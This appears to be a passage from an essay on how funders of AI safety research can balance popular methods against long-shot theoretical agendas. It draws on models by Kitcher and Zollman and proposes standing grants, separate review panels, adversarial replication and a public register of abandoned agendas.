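Companies may pay for safety research that improves their products and neglect the rest. Suppose that cross-examination again has a p of 0.3, but success with probes is worth three times as much to Kitcher's prize-seekers because companies can also use probes in their products. All 20 researchers then work on probes, and their chance of solving the original problem falls from 68% to 49%, although nobody has learned anything new about either method.

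The opposite worry is that protected theory will tie up people the field badly needs. Someone who can do original mathematics might also design a good monitoring system, and an agenda with no feasible test could keep that person busy for ten years. The calculation with 20 researchers supports this worry too, since assigning nine of them to a long shot did more harm than assigning none.

Crowding out currently looks like the bigger of the two dangers, though the evidence is thin. The clearest suspected case of over-investment in AI safety is sparse autoencoders, which attracted people because they were popular and seemed to work, not because anyone was protecting them. Theoretical agendas have mostly struggled to fund a few salaries. Their researchers are also less interchangeable than they are in the model. Abram Demski went back to his own research without a salary after leaving MIRI, so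 ending his funding would not necessarily have produced another engineer for a monitoring team.

This judgement could change if a large funder started giving long grants to dozens of untestable theories, because the loss of capable people would soon matter more. A funder can track this loss by asking applicants what they would work on if the grant fell through. If most of them name another safety agenda, protection is taking people from the rest of the field, which loses much less if most say they would leave or carry on unpaid.

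### What funders can do

The simplest way to sustain a long-shot agenda is a small grant that supports two to four people for several years and that the funder won't cancel after one bad result. Kitcher's model supports this for agendas with diminishing returns, but not for those that need a critical mass. Some evidence also comes from American biology. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and reviews people after five years, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also more flops. They were among the best biologists in the country, though, and a similar grant may do less for an average team.

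Funders also need to avoid relying on one another to support long shots. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the explorer bears the burden and the whole group benefits, so people acting alone tend to do too little of it. Before dropping an agenda, a funder should find out who else supports it. In the example above, the first person on a long shot adds nearly twice as much as the fourth, so an agenda's last remaining grant is worth more than the same grant to an agenda with plenty of other money. Funders who talk to each other can also avoid protecting the same long shot while a better one disappears.

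A second option is to have different people judge the struggling agendas. Reviewers who have just recommended a popular method may judge its rival harshly, and a panel that ranks all proposals together will tend to rank every long shot last. But outsiders know less about the work. Danielle Li studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health and found that they were both better informed and more biased about work close to their own. She concluded that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A funder could therefore give long shots a separate budget and panel, ask specialists to write factual assessments, and leave the scoring to people with no stake in the agenda. Li didn't test that arrangement, so funders would be guessing that it keeps most of the knowledge and removes some of the bias.

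Adversarial replication means paying someone who disagrees with a result to repeat the test. A sceptic should repeat a promising result, and a supporter of the agenda should repeat a negative one, since the supporter has the most reason to look for a bug or an unfair comparison. The supporter should use a different model or measurement where possible.

Some evidence suggests that AI safety needs more checking of published results. Navaie's small survey found no cited replications, and the comparison with random autoencoders came years after the successes it called into question. *Novelty versus Replicability* gives a reason to expect that researchers won't do enough of this checking unprompted. It is much less clear whether paying opponents produces better verdicts than paying neutral teams. Opponents may look harder for mistakes, but they can also design a test that the other side will never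 accept, so both sides should agree on the design before anyone runs it.

Finally, the field could keep a public register of abandoned agendas, extending Lakatos's idea of a public record. Each entry should give the central claim, the tests and their results, and the reason for stopping. The reason matters because someone considering another attempt should respond very differently to a failed method than to a lack of money. Such an entry would have helped outsiders learn from MIRI's private research. If the details are dangerous, the entry can omit them and still record whether the main problem was the theory, the staff or the time available.

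Nobody seems to have tested whether a register like this changes what researchers do, so it has the weakest direct evidence of the four. A model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, which Zollman describes, offers an indirect argument for it. In the model, corrections spread less widely than the claims they correct, on the assumption that only people who have heard the original claim will pass on its correction. A new researcher could therefore hear about an exciting method and never hear that it failed, unless there is an obvious place to look.

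A register would take little work, since each team might need a day to write its entry. The main risk is that readers take a listing as proof that an agenda has failed for good. For a very small agenda, spreading every failure could also cause the early collapse that Zollman worried about. A standing grant protects against that better than silence does, because its researchers can publish bad results without losing their jobs.
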